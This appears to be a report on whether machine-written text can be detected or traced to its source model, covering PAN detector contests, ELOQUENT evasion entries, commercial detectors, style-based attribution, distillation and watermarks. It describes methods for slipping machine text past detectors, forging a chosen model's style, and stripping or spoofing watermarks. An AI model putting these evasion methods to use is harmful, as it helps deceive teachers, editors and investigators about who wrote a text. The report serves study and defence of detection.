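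A check for machine writing also misses forgers who write the text themselves. A detector would not have flagged Jamie Starbuck's forged e-mails, because he wrote them himself.

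## Can detectors recognise machine text that has been disguised?

Good detectors catch most disguised machine text if their training data included similar disguises. They do much worse on text unlike that data, and worst on text that a model wrote and a person then edited. The fullest record comes from PAN's Voight-Kampff task, where some teams build detectors and others try to fool them.

### How a detector reaches a verdict

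A trained classifier learns from thousands of texts labelled as human or machine. PAN supplies a simple one as a baseline that teams should be able to beat. It counts 1,000 short word sequences in each text, gives more weight to sequences that few texts contain, and finds the dividing line that best separates the two groups. Most teams instead take a neural network that has already learned a language and fine-tune it, or train it further, on the labelled texts. Both kinds of classifier learn whatever separates the groups in their examples, including accidental differences. If the human examples are all Victorian novels, a classifier may learn that "whilst" is a sign of a human author.

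Probability-based tests need no labelled examples. A language model builds text from words it considers likely, so machine text tends to have low perplexity, the measure of how improbable a model finds a text. But perplexity alone can mislead. A chatbot's story about beekeeping on the moon contains many unlikely words because the request was odd, and a contract drafted by a lawyer contains mostly likely ones. Binoculars, a test that researchers published in 2024, corrects for this by using two closely related language models:

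score = log(perplexity of the text) / log(cross-perplexity)

Perplexity measures how unlikely the words in a text are according to one model. Cross-perplexity measures how unlikely another model's predictions at the same points are according to the first model, and it rises when the subject is odd. The score is the log perplexity divided by the log cross-perplexity. Suppose the moon story and a woman's letter about her garden both have a log perplexity of 2.8. If the log cross-perplexity is 3.5 for the story and 2.7 for the letter, their scores are 0.80 and 1.04. With a cut-off of 0.9, the test correctly classifies the story as machine-written and the letter as human, although their perplexity is the same.

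Anyone can also ask a leading chatbot whether a human or a machine wrote a text. Chatbots aren't trained specifically for this, but they are trained on enormous amounts of writing, and they can give reasons and quote the passages that support them. Until recently they did worse than detectors trained for the task, and many people mocked *Granta* for asking Claude about its disputed story.

### 2024: picking the human out of a pair

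In the first Voight-Kampff task, each problem paired a person's text with a machine's, and the detector had to pick out the human's. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, ran 30 teams' detectors and 13 of their own on 70 versions of the test. The best detector, which combined Binoculars with two fine-tuned language models, scored 0.924.

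Disguise mostly failed, partly because each disguised text was paired with a human one, which made detection easier. For example, if a detector normally flags texts that score 0.50 or more for machine writing, a disguised text that scores 0.40 would pass as human on its own. Paired with a human text that scores 0.10, it would be caught, because the detector only has to choose the more human of the two. A disguise therefore had to make the machine text look more human than the human text paired with it.

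The detectors also faced few attacks. Of the 35 teams that registered for ELOQUENT, the partner workshop where teams write texts to fool PAN's detectors, only three submitted any, and their entries differed mainly in which language model wrote them. Every set of texts fooled some detectors some of the time, but none consistently fooled the better ones.

Detectors struggled most with very short texts and texts in unexpected languages, and almost as much with texts in which lookalike characters replaced ordinary letters. Short texts and unexpected languages would be of little use to a forger who needs a full-length letter in English, and an analyst can change the lookalike characters back.

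Some of the detectors performed poorly. The organisers included a program that only compared the lengths of the two texts, as a check on the data, and it ranked above ten of the 30 entries.

### 2025: one text at a time

In 2025 each detector judged one text at a time, which is closer to what a teacher or an editor does. The organisers took the human texts from news articles, nineteenth-century novels and the essays that volunteers had written for the experiments on disguising style. They had 14 language models write counterparts from summaries of these texts, and for the essays and novels told them to copy the original writer's style. The test also included 1,000 machine texts that the organisers had disguised in other ways and 285 from ELOQUENT's teams.

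Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, ranked 24 teams by the mean of five measures, including AUC-ROC, F1 and c@1. The table gives some of the results.

| Detector | Mean score | Human texts wrongly flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner (Macko) | 0.989 | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Second place | 0.929 | 2.0% | 10.7% |
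| Baseline that counts word sequences | 0.922 | 10.6% | 9.3% |
| 21st place | 0.870 | 100% | 0% |
| Binoculars baseline | 0.863 | 26.3% | 17.3% |

Macko fine-tuned a language model on PAN's texts, some of them altered with lookalike characters, and chose the final version by testing candidates on 2,000 texts from 18 other collections in seven languages. This guards against a detector that works only on PAN's data. Most other teams did about as well as the word-counting baseline or worse. Bevendorff and colleagues count eight entries that beat the baseline, but the eighth has exactly the baseline's score on every measure, so it may be the baseline under another name.

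The entry in 21st place flagged every human text as machine-written and still scored higher than Binoculars. Most of the test texts were written by machines, so a detector that labels everything machine-written is usually right, and the mean score doesn't count false positives separately. A school choosing a detector by its mean score could end up with one that flags every student's work. An earlier draft of the results gave all the teams much lower scores because of an error in scoring the ELOQUENT texts.

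Some disguises worked much better than others. DIPPER, a paraphrasing program, got 42% of its texts past Macko's detector, but it often produced long strings of punctuation or near-random words. None of the organisers' other disguises affected that detector at all. Against the other detectors, telling a model to write in an unusual way was sometimes enough to get most of its texts through. Several disguises worked better against the ten best detectors than against all the detectors as a group, which suggests that some of the top ten had learned peculiarities of the training data.

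The test included 72 essays by people who had tried to hide their own style, and the detectors seldom misclassified these as machine-written. Someone who disguises a complaint by hand is therefore unlikely to make it look like a chatbot's work.

### ELOQUENT's texts in 2025

ELOQUENT's organisers chose 22 human texts, including part of the Maastricht Treaty and a Nobel Peace Prize speech, and gave the teams only a summary of each. The teams used models to write new texts from the summaries, but had no access to the detectors they had to fool. Each set's score was 1 minus c@1, averaged over all of PAN's detectors, so for machine texts it is roughly the share that passed as human.

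The most evasive set of texts scored 0.63, averaged over strong and weak detectors. Macko's detector did well on ELOQUENT's texts, while most other detectors scored between 0.7 and 0.8. One team used the same small model to write four sets, and these scored 0.08, 0.14, 0.44 and 0.62, so the choice of disguise can matter more than the choice of model.

Bevendorff and colleagues report 13 sets of 22 texts in their abstract but list ten sets from five teams in their results. The test data contained 285 ELOQUENT texts, one fewer than 13 full sets would contain, so the detectors probably judged 13 sets and the results leave out three.

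The detectors also wrongly flagged ELOQUENT's 22 human texts 15% of the time on average. Bevendorff and colleagues attribute all of these errors to two texts, the Maastricht Treaty and an introduction to language models, but two texts out of 22 could produce an error rate of at most 9%, even if every detector got both wrong. At least some of the other errors come from the detector that flagged everything. The treaty, written in 1992, is still a useful warning that detectors can mistake formulaic human prose for machine text.

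### 2026: imitation and unfamiliar styles

For 2026, PAN's organisers told models to imitate a specific human author and warned teams to expect new models or unknown disguises in the test. Teams were reporting their final places in July, and the organisers' overview was scheduled for the CLEF conference in Jena in September. The second-placed detector had a mean score of 0.974, so the winner scored at least that, and the seventh had 0.887. The second-placed team trained three versions of its detector on the same texts, which it had selected from three collections. They scored 0.882, 0.96 and 0.974, and the best one calibrated the predictions of the 0.96 version.

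*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes the seventh-placed detector, which combines a neural network with measures of style such as how many words a text uses only once. It scored 0.979 on the 2025 test texts and 0.891 on the 2026 ones, so the 2026 test was much harder, at least for this detector. Another version had an AUC-ROC of 0.880 but a c@1 of only 0.475, because it still gave most machine texts higher scores than human ones but its cut-off was in the wrong place for the 2026 texts. A buyer can't see this problem in advance, because a cut-off that works on the seller's examples may fail on the buyer's texts.

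Condrey's explanation is that classifiers rely on clues that disappear when the texts change. The clearest example comes from a separate 2026 task, which was to tell human from machine reasoning. The training texts were all mathematics, but 84% of the test texts came from other fields. One model's habit of announcing its "Final Answer" was a strong clue in 94% of the training examples but appeared in none of the test texts. A trained classifier's F1 fell from 0.97 on examples like its training texts to 0.69 on the test. Condrey won the task, with an F1 of 0.85, by having two Claude models classify the texts and using the trained classifier only when they disagreed.

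On the attacking side, Galat and Rizoiu (2026) report in *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff* that their texts took the top five places. They also built detectors modelled on the 2025 winner and retrained them on disguised text to see which disguises would still work. The table shows how many disguised texts written by a Claude model passed as human.

| Disguise | Share that passed retrained detectors |
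|---|---|
| The method that won in 2025 | about 2% |
| Imitating the human texts in the detectors' training data | under 1% |
| A kind of writing absent from the training data | about 80% |

Before retraining, the 2025 method got 99% of the Claude model's texts past a standard detector. Published disguises may not last long, because a detector's maker can collect examples and retrain. Copying the human examples also failed, probably because the detectors knew that kind of writing best. Switching to a kind of writing that the detectors had never seen did work. Adding about 1,000 human passages of that kind to the training data did not help the detectors, and the share of texts that passed rose slightly, to 85%.

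Detectors trained only on PAN's 2025 data caught most of the texts that got past the retrained detectors, but missed some that the retrained detectors caught. An analyst who uses two detectors with different training would therefore be harder to fool, though treating a text as machine-written if either detector flags it also leads to more false accusations. The experiment used only 20 topics, and the researchers' own detectors may be weaker than commercial ones.

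The team whose entries placed sixth and seventh trained a model to fool one stand-in detector. Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026), in *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, report that training raised the share of its texts that passed this detector from 1.5% to 98.5%. The advantage carried over only partly to PAN's detectors, which the team could not test against. Mutant-X had the same weakness when it disguised human authors. Tommasel and Rodriguez also found that the successful texts were no closer to good human writing, because the model had learned to exploit what that detector overlooked rather than to write like a person.

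### Commercial detectors and practised readers

PAN's detectors are research programs, but most schools and publishers buy a commercial service. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago, compares three commercial detectors, Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero, with a free one. The tests included machine text that had been run through a "humanizer", a tool that rewords text so that detectors will miss it. The commercial detectors did better than the free one. Pangram almost never mistook human writing for machine writing or the reverse, even on humanized text and on passages of 50 words or fewer.

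Jabarian and Imas suggest that buyers first decide how many false accusations they can tolerate and then compare how much machine text each detector catches within that limit. Only Pangram could keep wrongly flagged human texts to 0.5% without losing accuracy. This result could change, since sellers of humanizers and of detectors both keep updating their products.

Some people are also very good detectors. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer paid people to judge whether 300 English non-fiction articles were written by a human or a machine. Readers who seldom used language models did little better than guessing. The majority vote of five readers who often used them for writing misjudged only one article, even though some of the machine texts had been paraphrased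 or humanized. Most of the automatic detectors in the study did worse. These readers noticed words that chatbots overuse, but they also judged how formal, original and clear an article was, and swapping words is less likely to change those qualities.

Having five practised readers vote on every school essay is too expensive, but it could be worthwhile when a single accusation might end somebody's career.

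### Asking a frontier model

In late 2026, Desai and colleagues tested how well prompted language models recognise machine-written text, using 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, including essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. The models read one document at a time and judged its prose and its ideas separately. Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, recognised 97% of the fully machine-written texts, the same share as the detector Pangram. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts certainly written by humans, and Pangram flagged none.

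Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate model on a smaller sample of 860 documents. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements for each combination of human and machine work.

| Prose by | Ideas by | Fable 5.2 on prose | Fable 5.2 on ideas | Opus 5.5 on ideas | Pangram on prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Human | Machine | 100 | 98 | 64 | 96 |
| Machine | Machine | 97 | 89 | 89 | 97 |
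| Machine | Human | 81 | 99 | 96 | not scored |

The models have improved quickly. GPT-4o (2024) judged both prose and ideas correctly for 27% of these documents, GPT-5.2 (2025) for 59%, and Fable 5.2 for 91%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was also cheaper than Pangram, at $27 per thousand documents compared with $376.

The collections were public, so the models might have seen some of the texts in training. Desai and colleagues therefore also tested them on 200 stories that appeared after their knowledge cutoffs, and accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. But most of the machine texts in the main test were undisguised, so the 97% doesn't show how well these models would do against ELOQUENT's teams. One of the paper's authors works at Pangram Labs, although the paper's main conclusion is that general models now match Pangram.

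The models' explanations agreed with earlier research on machine writing. They treated heavily hedged claims as a sign of machine prose, a story that spells out its moral as a sign of machine ideas, and precise technical detail as a sign of human ideas. Some of their reasons were poor, however. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Opus 5.5 cited a date in the text as proof that the text was older than language models. When it used this argument on human texts that a model had reworded, its accuracy on prose fell from 80% to 35%. Dates did not usually decide the verdict, though. When the researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents, the three strongest models they tried changed at most four verdicts each on prose or ideas, no more than when the models judged the same text twice.

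### Who gets falsely accused

Even a low false positive rate can produce many false accusations when a large institution checks many texts. If a university used PAN's 2025 winner on 10,000 essays that students had written themselves, its false positive rate of 0.6% would lead to about 60 false accusations. The word-counting baseline would lead to more than 1,000. When few students cheat, false accusations can outnumber correct ones, as the earlier arithmetic on searching a forum showed.

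Pangram did much better in Desai and colleagues' test. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, no errors in 9,687 texts means a true error rate of at most about 0.03%, or three false accusations per 10,000 essays. That figure holds only for English texts like those in the collections. Desai and colleagues left all non-English texts out of this calculation because they suspected that some involved machine translation.

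Recent writing may also be harder to judge. Among news articles published after the models' release, the strongest models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of those that Pangram classified as human. Some of these may be machine texts that Pangram missed, since nobody could confirm who had written them. The comparison also can't show how often Pangram mistakes human writing for machine text, because it treats Pangram's labels as correct.

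Short texts are risky for prompted models too. In the reasoning task, Condrey found that both Claude models tended to answer "AI" when a text was short and offered few clues, so they made the same mistake. If an accuser asks a second chatbot for confirmation, its agreement may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems.

### When a person and a model both wrote the text

All the detectors do worse on text that people and machines wrote together. In 2025 PAN ran a second contest in which teams had to sort texts into six categories of human and machine collaboration. The organisers provided more than half a million examples. The best program's F1 was 0.65, compared with 0.48 for the baseline. The table shows how many texts in each category that program recognised and how many training examples it had.

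| How the text came about | Training examples | Recognised by the best program |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote all of it | 75,270 | 63% |
| A person wrote it, then a model polished it | 95,398 | 85% |
| A model wrote it, then a model disguised it as human | 91,232 | 68% |
| A person began it, then a model continued | 10,740 | 74% |
| People and models wrote different parts | 14,910 | 95% |
| A model wrote it, then a person edited it | 1,368 | 2% |

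Every team recognised fewer than 10% of the machine texts that people had edited, while random guessing among the six categories would get about 17%. One cause is the shortage of training examples. The best program's mistakes suggest a more basic cause, which is that these texts resemble human writing. It classified 39% of them as human writing that a model had polished, and 17% as entirely human. A student who had a chatbot write an essay and then edited it would often look to the program like a student who had only asked for help with the wording.

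The same program also made the opposite mistake, which is at least as serious. It classified a third of the entirely human texts as machine-polished. In a school that allows no help from AI, each of these errors would be a false accusation.

The 95% for texts with alternating human and machine parts probably overstates real performance. All 12,500 of the test texts came from a single collection, which combined human and machine sentences in four fixed patterns. A program could do well by recognising those patterns, but real collaborators alternate less regularly.

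Joint authorship is hard to detect because the categories describe how a text was written, but a detector has only the finished text. A model chooses the final wording both when it polishes a person's draft and when it disguises another model's draft. The best detector mistook 24% of the disguised machine texts for polished human ones, even though it was trained on more than 90,000 examples of each. More data of the same kind is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

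Desai and colleagues get around part of this problem by judging ideas separately from prose. Fable 5.2 recognised human ideas in machine prose 99% of the time, so it could in principle support a student who says that the argument is hers and only the wording came from a chatbot. Its verdicts on the prose were less reliable, at 81%. When a person wrote up a model's ideas in their own words, Fable 5.2 recognised the machine's ideas 98% of the time, Opus 5.5 64% and Gemini 4 Argon only 30%, so a teacher's verdict on such an essay could depend on which chatbot she asked.

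The PAN collection closest to everyday use was also among the hardest. It contained 1,115 texts based on the organisers' own work, such as e-mails, reports and replies to reviewers, some of which they had polished with GPT-4o and then edited again. The contest's best program overall classified only 40% of them correctly, and no team reached 48%.

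## Can a text be traced to the model that wrote it?

If nobody has reworded a text, its style often reveals which of the biggest AI laboratories made the model that wrote it, but rarely the exact model. Style can't prove where a text came from, because a model can pick up another model's habits in training, and a person can have a text reworded to resemble a different model's writing.

Model attribution can identify a laboratory such as Anthropic, a family such as Claude Opus, or an exact model such as Claude Opus 5.5. An investigator who knows the laboratory knows which company to ask for records. The exact model also limits when the text could have been written, since a letter that Opus 5.5 wrote can't be older than September 2026, when Anthropic released it.

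### Naming the laboratory

Desai and colleagues collected 25 short stories, 25 news articles and 25 opinion pieces from each of 34 models, made by 11 laboratories and released between September 2024 and October 2026. They gave five models one text at a time and asked which model had written it, without providing a list of candidates. The table shows how often each of the five was right.

| What the model had to name | Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Argon (Google) | Sol (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
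|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, all texts | 59.9% | 49.7% | 44.8% | 22.6% | 11.1% |
| Laboratory, texts from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google | 99.8% | 97.8% | 97.5% | 58.8% | 28.7% |
| Laboratory, texts from the other eight | 35.1% | 19.8% | 12.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Family, all texts | 41.0% | 31.6% | 27.9% | 7.9% | 3.1% |
| Exact model, all texts | 10.7% | 5.8% | 7.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The top three models almost always named the right laboratory for texts from the three biggest laboratories. Opus 5.5 also identified the laboratories behind GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, which were released after it, so a laboratory's models seem to share some features of style from one release to the next. Sol and DeepSeek mostly answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" regardless of the text.

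The 99.8% figure measures recall, but an investigator needs to know precision, or how often Fable 5.2 is right when it names a big laboratory. Fable 5.2 got about 1,000 of the roughly 1,600 texts from the other eight laboratories wrong. If all those wrong answers named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, then only about half of its answers naming one of those three were right. The true share is probably higher, because some wrong answers may have named another of the eight. It would also be higher in everyday use, where most machine text presumably comes from the big three.

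The top three models described each big laboratory's style in much the same way. In their explanations, GPT hedges its claims, points out gaps in the evidence and often uses aphorisms. Claude treats opposing views charitably, has a dry wit and ends quietly. Gemini piles up adjectives and clichés, and invents sources and quotations in its news articles. GPT also leaves out the comma before "and" in a list, Claude puts spaces around its dashes, and Gemini mixes curly and straight quotation marks. Fable 5.2 relied partly on mixed quotation marks when it correctly attributed a story to Gemini 3 Flash, with 40% confidence. Such clues are easily lost, because many websites and word processors convert all quotation marks to one kind.

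A text's vocabulary can often identify the model that wrote it, even without word order. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a trained program identified which of five chat systems had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, and 88.9% when the words were in random order. Formatting alone, such as headings and bullet points, was enough for 73.1% accuracy.

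### Naming the exact model

Exact identification almost always fails for new models. In Desai and colleagues' test, Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of the texts by the three oldest models, all released before mid-2025. For the 24 models released in 2026, it named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts, and Opus 5.5 did so for none. Both usually named an older model from the same laboratory instead.

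The likely reason is that a detector's training data contains little text from a newly released model. Obscure human writers are hard to identify for the same reason. Future detectors will probably recognise the models of 2026, but by then people will be using newer ones.

Identifying a model is much easier for someone who can still send it messages. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* cites a tool that tells 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy by sending each system eight specially written messages. A customer could use this to check which model a service is running, but it doesn't help someone who has only a text, such as a letter.

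### When one model learns from another

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on text produced by another model, the "teacher". The student learns to predict the teacher's next word, so it picks up the teacher's vocabulary, punctuation and ways of ending a story as well as its knowledge. A program that identifies authors by style may therefore attribute the student's text to the teacher.

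*Two Birds with One Stone* (Rao, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) examined the mistakes of a program that attributes text to models. The program often attributed text by Alpaca, one of the first distilled chatbots, to OpenAI's models. Alpaca's makers built it on Meta's Llama but trained it further on text from an OpenAI model, and its style was much closer to that model's than to Llama's.

Desai and colleagues found the same pattern in current models. Their three strongest detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. But Fable 5.2 attributed 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by Kimi K2.6, Moonshot's two previous releases, to Moonshot. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and Zhipu of distilling Claude. The detectors also attributed most texts by xAI's Grok 4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and two MiniMax models to GPT. Elon Musk has testified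 that xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and US security agencies have said in an advisory that Alibaba and MiniMax distilled GPT-5.

A detector may also make such mistakes because it doesn't know a model and falls back on a famous name. Desai and colleagues think this accounts for most of the texts by downloadable models that the detectors called Claude's, because the detectors' explanations for those texts mentioned few of Claude's traits. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were exceptions. The detectors noted Claude's dry wit in their texts, and one detector or another also noted its spaced dashes and closing quotations. Opus 5.5 also attributed 88% of texts by the older Kimi K2 to Claude, but it found far fewer of Claude's traits in them. A measurement of style that didn't depend on the detectors' explanations showed the same shifts.

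Even a real resemblance doesn't prove deliberate copying. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that machines wrote 31% of the good-quality text on the web in August 2026. A laboratory that trains on recent web pages will therefore train on a good deal of Claude's and GPT's writing, even if it doesn't intend to.

### Comparing likelihoods

Most attribution programs are classifiers, which do badly when a new kind of text lacks the clues they learned. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called ATLAS that learns to predict each source's writing instead. It adjusts one language model slightly and separately for each source, so that one version becomes good at predicting GPT's texts and another at predicting Claude's, for example. To attribute a text, ATLAS compares the probabilities that the versions give to each word. LambdaG does something similar for human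 authors.

Multiplying the probabilities would let one odd word determine the result. Suppose a text has 100 words, and the Claude version gives 99 of them a probability 1.1 times as high as the GPT version does. The remaining word is an unusual product name, which the GPT version gives 20,000 times the probability that the Claude version does. The 99 small advantages multiply to about 12,500, so the text would be attributed to GPT because of the product name.

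ATLAS limits how much each word can count. A version scores 1 for a word if no other version gives that word a higher probability. Otherwise, its score is its probability divided by the highest probability any version gives that word. In the example, Claude's version scores about 99 points out of 100. GPT's version scores 1 for the product name and 1/1.1 for each of the other 99 words, a total of 91, so ATLAS attributes the text to Claude.

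Ko and colleagues tested whether passages of 90 to 220 words could be traced to GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral or Llama. They call these "families", but each label covers all of a developer's models of that name, so the test is closer to identifying the developer. They trained every method on the oldest of four versions from each family, using news, encyclopedia articles, academic writing and product reviews. For testing, they added patents and answers from a question-and-answer site, newer versions of the models, or both. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

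| What was new in the test | ATLAS | Best of nine other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Kind of text | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| Version of the model | 84.3% | 72.0% |
| Both | 74.3% | 65.3% |

The methods perform equally well on familiar material, so a seller's claim of 99% accuracy is almost no help in choosing between them. ATLAS does better than the others when the model that wrote the text is newer than the training data, which is usually the case. Its accuracy fell by 15 points on a new model version and by less than 2 on a new kind of text. For human authors, a change of genre reduces accuracy most. The comparison is a little unfair, because a patent and an encyclopedia article of the same length differ less than an essay and a text message do.

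ATLAS still misidentified the source of about a quarter of the texts in the hardest test, although the true source was always one of the five. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that it works only with a fixed set of sources and leave adding new ones to future work.

This limit can produce misleading attributions. Ko and colleagues trained ATLAS on only GPT, Claude and Gemini, then gave it texts by models from other developers. It attributed 85% of Kimi K2.6's texts to Claude. Fable 5.2, which could give any answer, attributed 77% of the Kimi K2.6 texts it saw to the model's developer, Moonshot. Both results can be right, because Kimi K2.6 may resemble Claude more than it resembles GPT or Gemini and still have habits of its own.

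A distilled model's resemblance to its teacher can help a company that suspects copying. ATLAS identified the teacher of all six distilled models whose teachers were public, attributing between 63% and 94% of each model's texts to it. It traced two students of GPT to GPT even though their makers had built them on different base models. ATLAS can also reject a text if none of its adjusted versions of a model predicts the text better than the unadjusted model does. Rejection works worst on the models that are easiest to mistake for another company's. ATLAS rejected 68% and 75% of the texts by two models with no reported distillation from these sources, but at most 0.4% of those by seven recent models, including Kimi K2.6.

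### Translation, synonyms and other languages

Rao and colleagues tested whether attribution survives rewording that isn't aimed at any particular model. Their program, DA-MTL, is a neural network with one output that separates human from machine text and another that names the source. Training it on both tasks together raised its F1 by about two points on average compared with networks that treated "human" as another source.

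They disguised 500 English texts written by eight older models, including GPT-4 and Llama. Mutant-X, the synonym-swapping program from the earlier work on human authors, lowered the attribution program's accuracy by between 0.6 and 9 points, depending on the model that wrote the text. Translation into French and back lowered it by between 4 and 17 points. The attribution program was already weak on some of these models. Its accuracy on Llama's texts was 57% before translation and about 40% after. With about 60 texts per model, small differences between models mean little. Rao and colleagues don't claim that DA-MTL resists a deliberate attack. Ko and colleagues found that its accuracy fell from 99.6% to 65.0% when both the kind of text and the model version were new.

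When Rao and colleagues trained a network to identify which model wrote a text in one language and tested it on another, its accuracy ranged from 21% to 89%. Accuracy was highest between related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), which studies attribution in English, Chinese and Persian, also notes that attribution doesn't always carry over between languages. A program that scores well on English text may therefore not do as well on, say, Persian news sites.

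### Forging a model's style

Imitating a particular model's style can mislead an investigator better than translating the text. In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a text by one model can pass for the work of another chosen model. They had Gemini, Claude, Grok and GPT summarise the same news stories, scientific papers, chat conversations and how-to articles. Classifiers choosing among the four models correctly identified the source of 85.9% of the unaltered summaries. The researchers then trained a small model, ForgePrint, to reword a summary towards the style of a chosen model while keeping its content.

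After ForgePrint reworded the summaries, the classifiers attributed them to the chosen target 60.8% of the time, averaged over all sources, targets and kinds of document, and to some model other than the true source 85.7% of the time. If ForgePrint had only spread the summaries evenly among the three wrong answers, each would have received about 29%, less than half the target's share. The best earlier method moved 75.2% of the summaries away from their source but only 33.1% to the target. As with human authors, hiding a style is easier than imitating a particular new one.

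ForgePrint had no access to the classifiers used to test it, so unlike Mutant-X, it wasn't exploiting the weaknesses of one particular program. Its rewrites also agreed with the original documents about as well as those of the best earlier methods, according to automatic checks. But success varied a lot. Claude was the hardest target, with a 39.7% success rate that ranged from 5% on scientific papers to 70% on news.

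When the classifiers had a fifth option, a model that anyone can download, ForgePrint's success on news summaries fell from about 70% to between 41% and 48%. But with further training, ForgePrint passed off 68% of news summaries by one such model, Google's Gemma, as the work of the chosen commercial model. This matters to anyone who pays for an expensive model and uses style to check that the seller isn't secretly running a free one.

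The classifiers were trained only on unaltered summaries. An investigator who also trained them on reworded summaries might catch many of these forgeries, but nobody has tested that against ForgePrint.

### A hidden signal instead of a style

A text's style can suggest which model wrote it, but people can imitate that style deliberately, and another model can pick it up through distillation, by training on the first model's outputs. Better proof of origin needs something that only the source could have made or recorded, such as a watermark that depends on a secret key, or an entry in the records of the company that runs the model.

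A text watermark is a hidden statistical signal that a provider adds while its model is writing. In a well-known scheme called KGW, a secret key and the preceding word together divide the vocabulary into a "green" part and a "red" part, with a new division at every word. The model gets a slight push towards green words. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count them. If the green part is half the vocabulary, ordinary text of *n* words should contain about *n*/2 green words, and the detector computes how far the actual count, *g*, lies above that:

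z = (g − n/2) / (√n / 2)

A 200-word text with 140 green words has z = 40/7.07, or about 5.7, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million texts. In a 20-word message with the same proportion, 14 green words, z is only 1.8, and about 6% of ordinary messages would have at least as many. Watermarks are therefore harder to detect in short texts. *Synthetic Text Detection in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) compared six watermarks with two ordinary detectors on disguised and undisguised text. The detectors did better on short texts, and the watermarks did better when an attacker replaced individual words, but neither approach was best in every case.

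A language model picks each word partly at random. In keyed sampling, the secret key determines these random choices without favouring any words. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) notes that this has little or no visible effect on the text.

A watermark can also carry a code that identifies the exact model version or even the customer, which style can't do. A 30-bit code is enough for this, since it has about a billion possible values.

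Rewording is the main threat to watermarks. New words are green only about half the time, and changing a word also changes how the scheme divides the vocabulary for the next one. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* (2025) reports that detection of Google's watermark drops sharply after a light paraphrase or a translation. *PURA* (2026) found that two existing schemes with 30-bit codes almost never recovered the right code after the paraphrasing program DIPPER reworded the text. Newer designs hide the signal in the meaning of sentences, which a paraphrase has to keep. One of them, *SAMark* (2026), detected 88.1% of heavily paraphrased book summaries at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 57.5% for the next best scheme. These figures are for one language model and come from a comparison run by SAMark's own designers.

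### False marks and secret keys

A watermark that survives editing also survives harmful editing. Suppose a company's chatbot writes that a medicine is not safe for children, and somebody deletes the word "not" before posting the answer online. Nearly all the marked words remain, so the detector still attributes the text to the company's model. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this piggyback spoofing in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*. They propose adding two signals to each word, one that withstands edits and one that breaks easily. A text with both signals is intact, while a text with only the sturdy one has been tampered with.

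Forgers may also try to make a watermarked text without starting from one the model wrote. In *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) argue that current schemes give limited protection against false attribution. They propose a scheme that prevents forgers from making watermarked texts unlike anything the model has written.

If the key is secret, a court or newspaper that wants to check a document has to show it to the company and trust the answer. *DHMark* (2026) describes a scheme with a public checking key, which lets outsiders verify a mark but not add one.

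Distillation can make watermarks misleading too, because a student model may inherit its teacher's watermark. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) treats this mainly as an advantage, since a company could detect copying by combining faint traces of the watermark across many of the student's outputs. But in a single text, an inherited watermark could point to the teacher instead of the student, just as an inherited style does.

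Providers also have to add a mark, either by choice or because the law requires it. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark machine-made text so that software can recognise it as such, but the mark doesn't have to identify the model. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026), a study by an independent expert, examines ways to mark text for this purpose.

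### PAN's watermarking contest

In 2026 PAN ran its first contest on watermarks. Programs had to mark existing political speeches, which is harder than adding a watermark while the text is being written. The organisers then altered the marked speeches in ways that the teams didn't know in advance, and the programs had to tell marked speeches from unmarked ones. The organisers ran marking and detection separately so that a program couldn't cheat by remembering the speeches. Bevendorff and colleagues point out that such marks could authenticate any text, including one that a person wrote.

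PAN's *Text Watermarking* gives a scoring rule that multiplies two numbers. The first is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of marked texts the program recognised and the share of unmarked texts it correctly identified as unmarked. The second is how similar the marked speech is to the original in wording or in meaning, whichever is higher.

| Entry | Overall score | Balanced accuracy | Similarity of wording | Similarity of meaning |
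|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.818 | 0.824 | 0.948 | 0.992 |
| Second place | 0.775 | 0.785 | 0.904 | 0.988 |
| Sixth place | 0.727 | 0.819 | 0.071 | 0.887 |
| KGW baseline | 0.633 | 0.720 | 0.014 | 0.880 |

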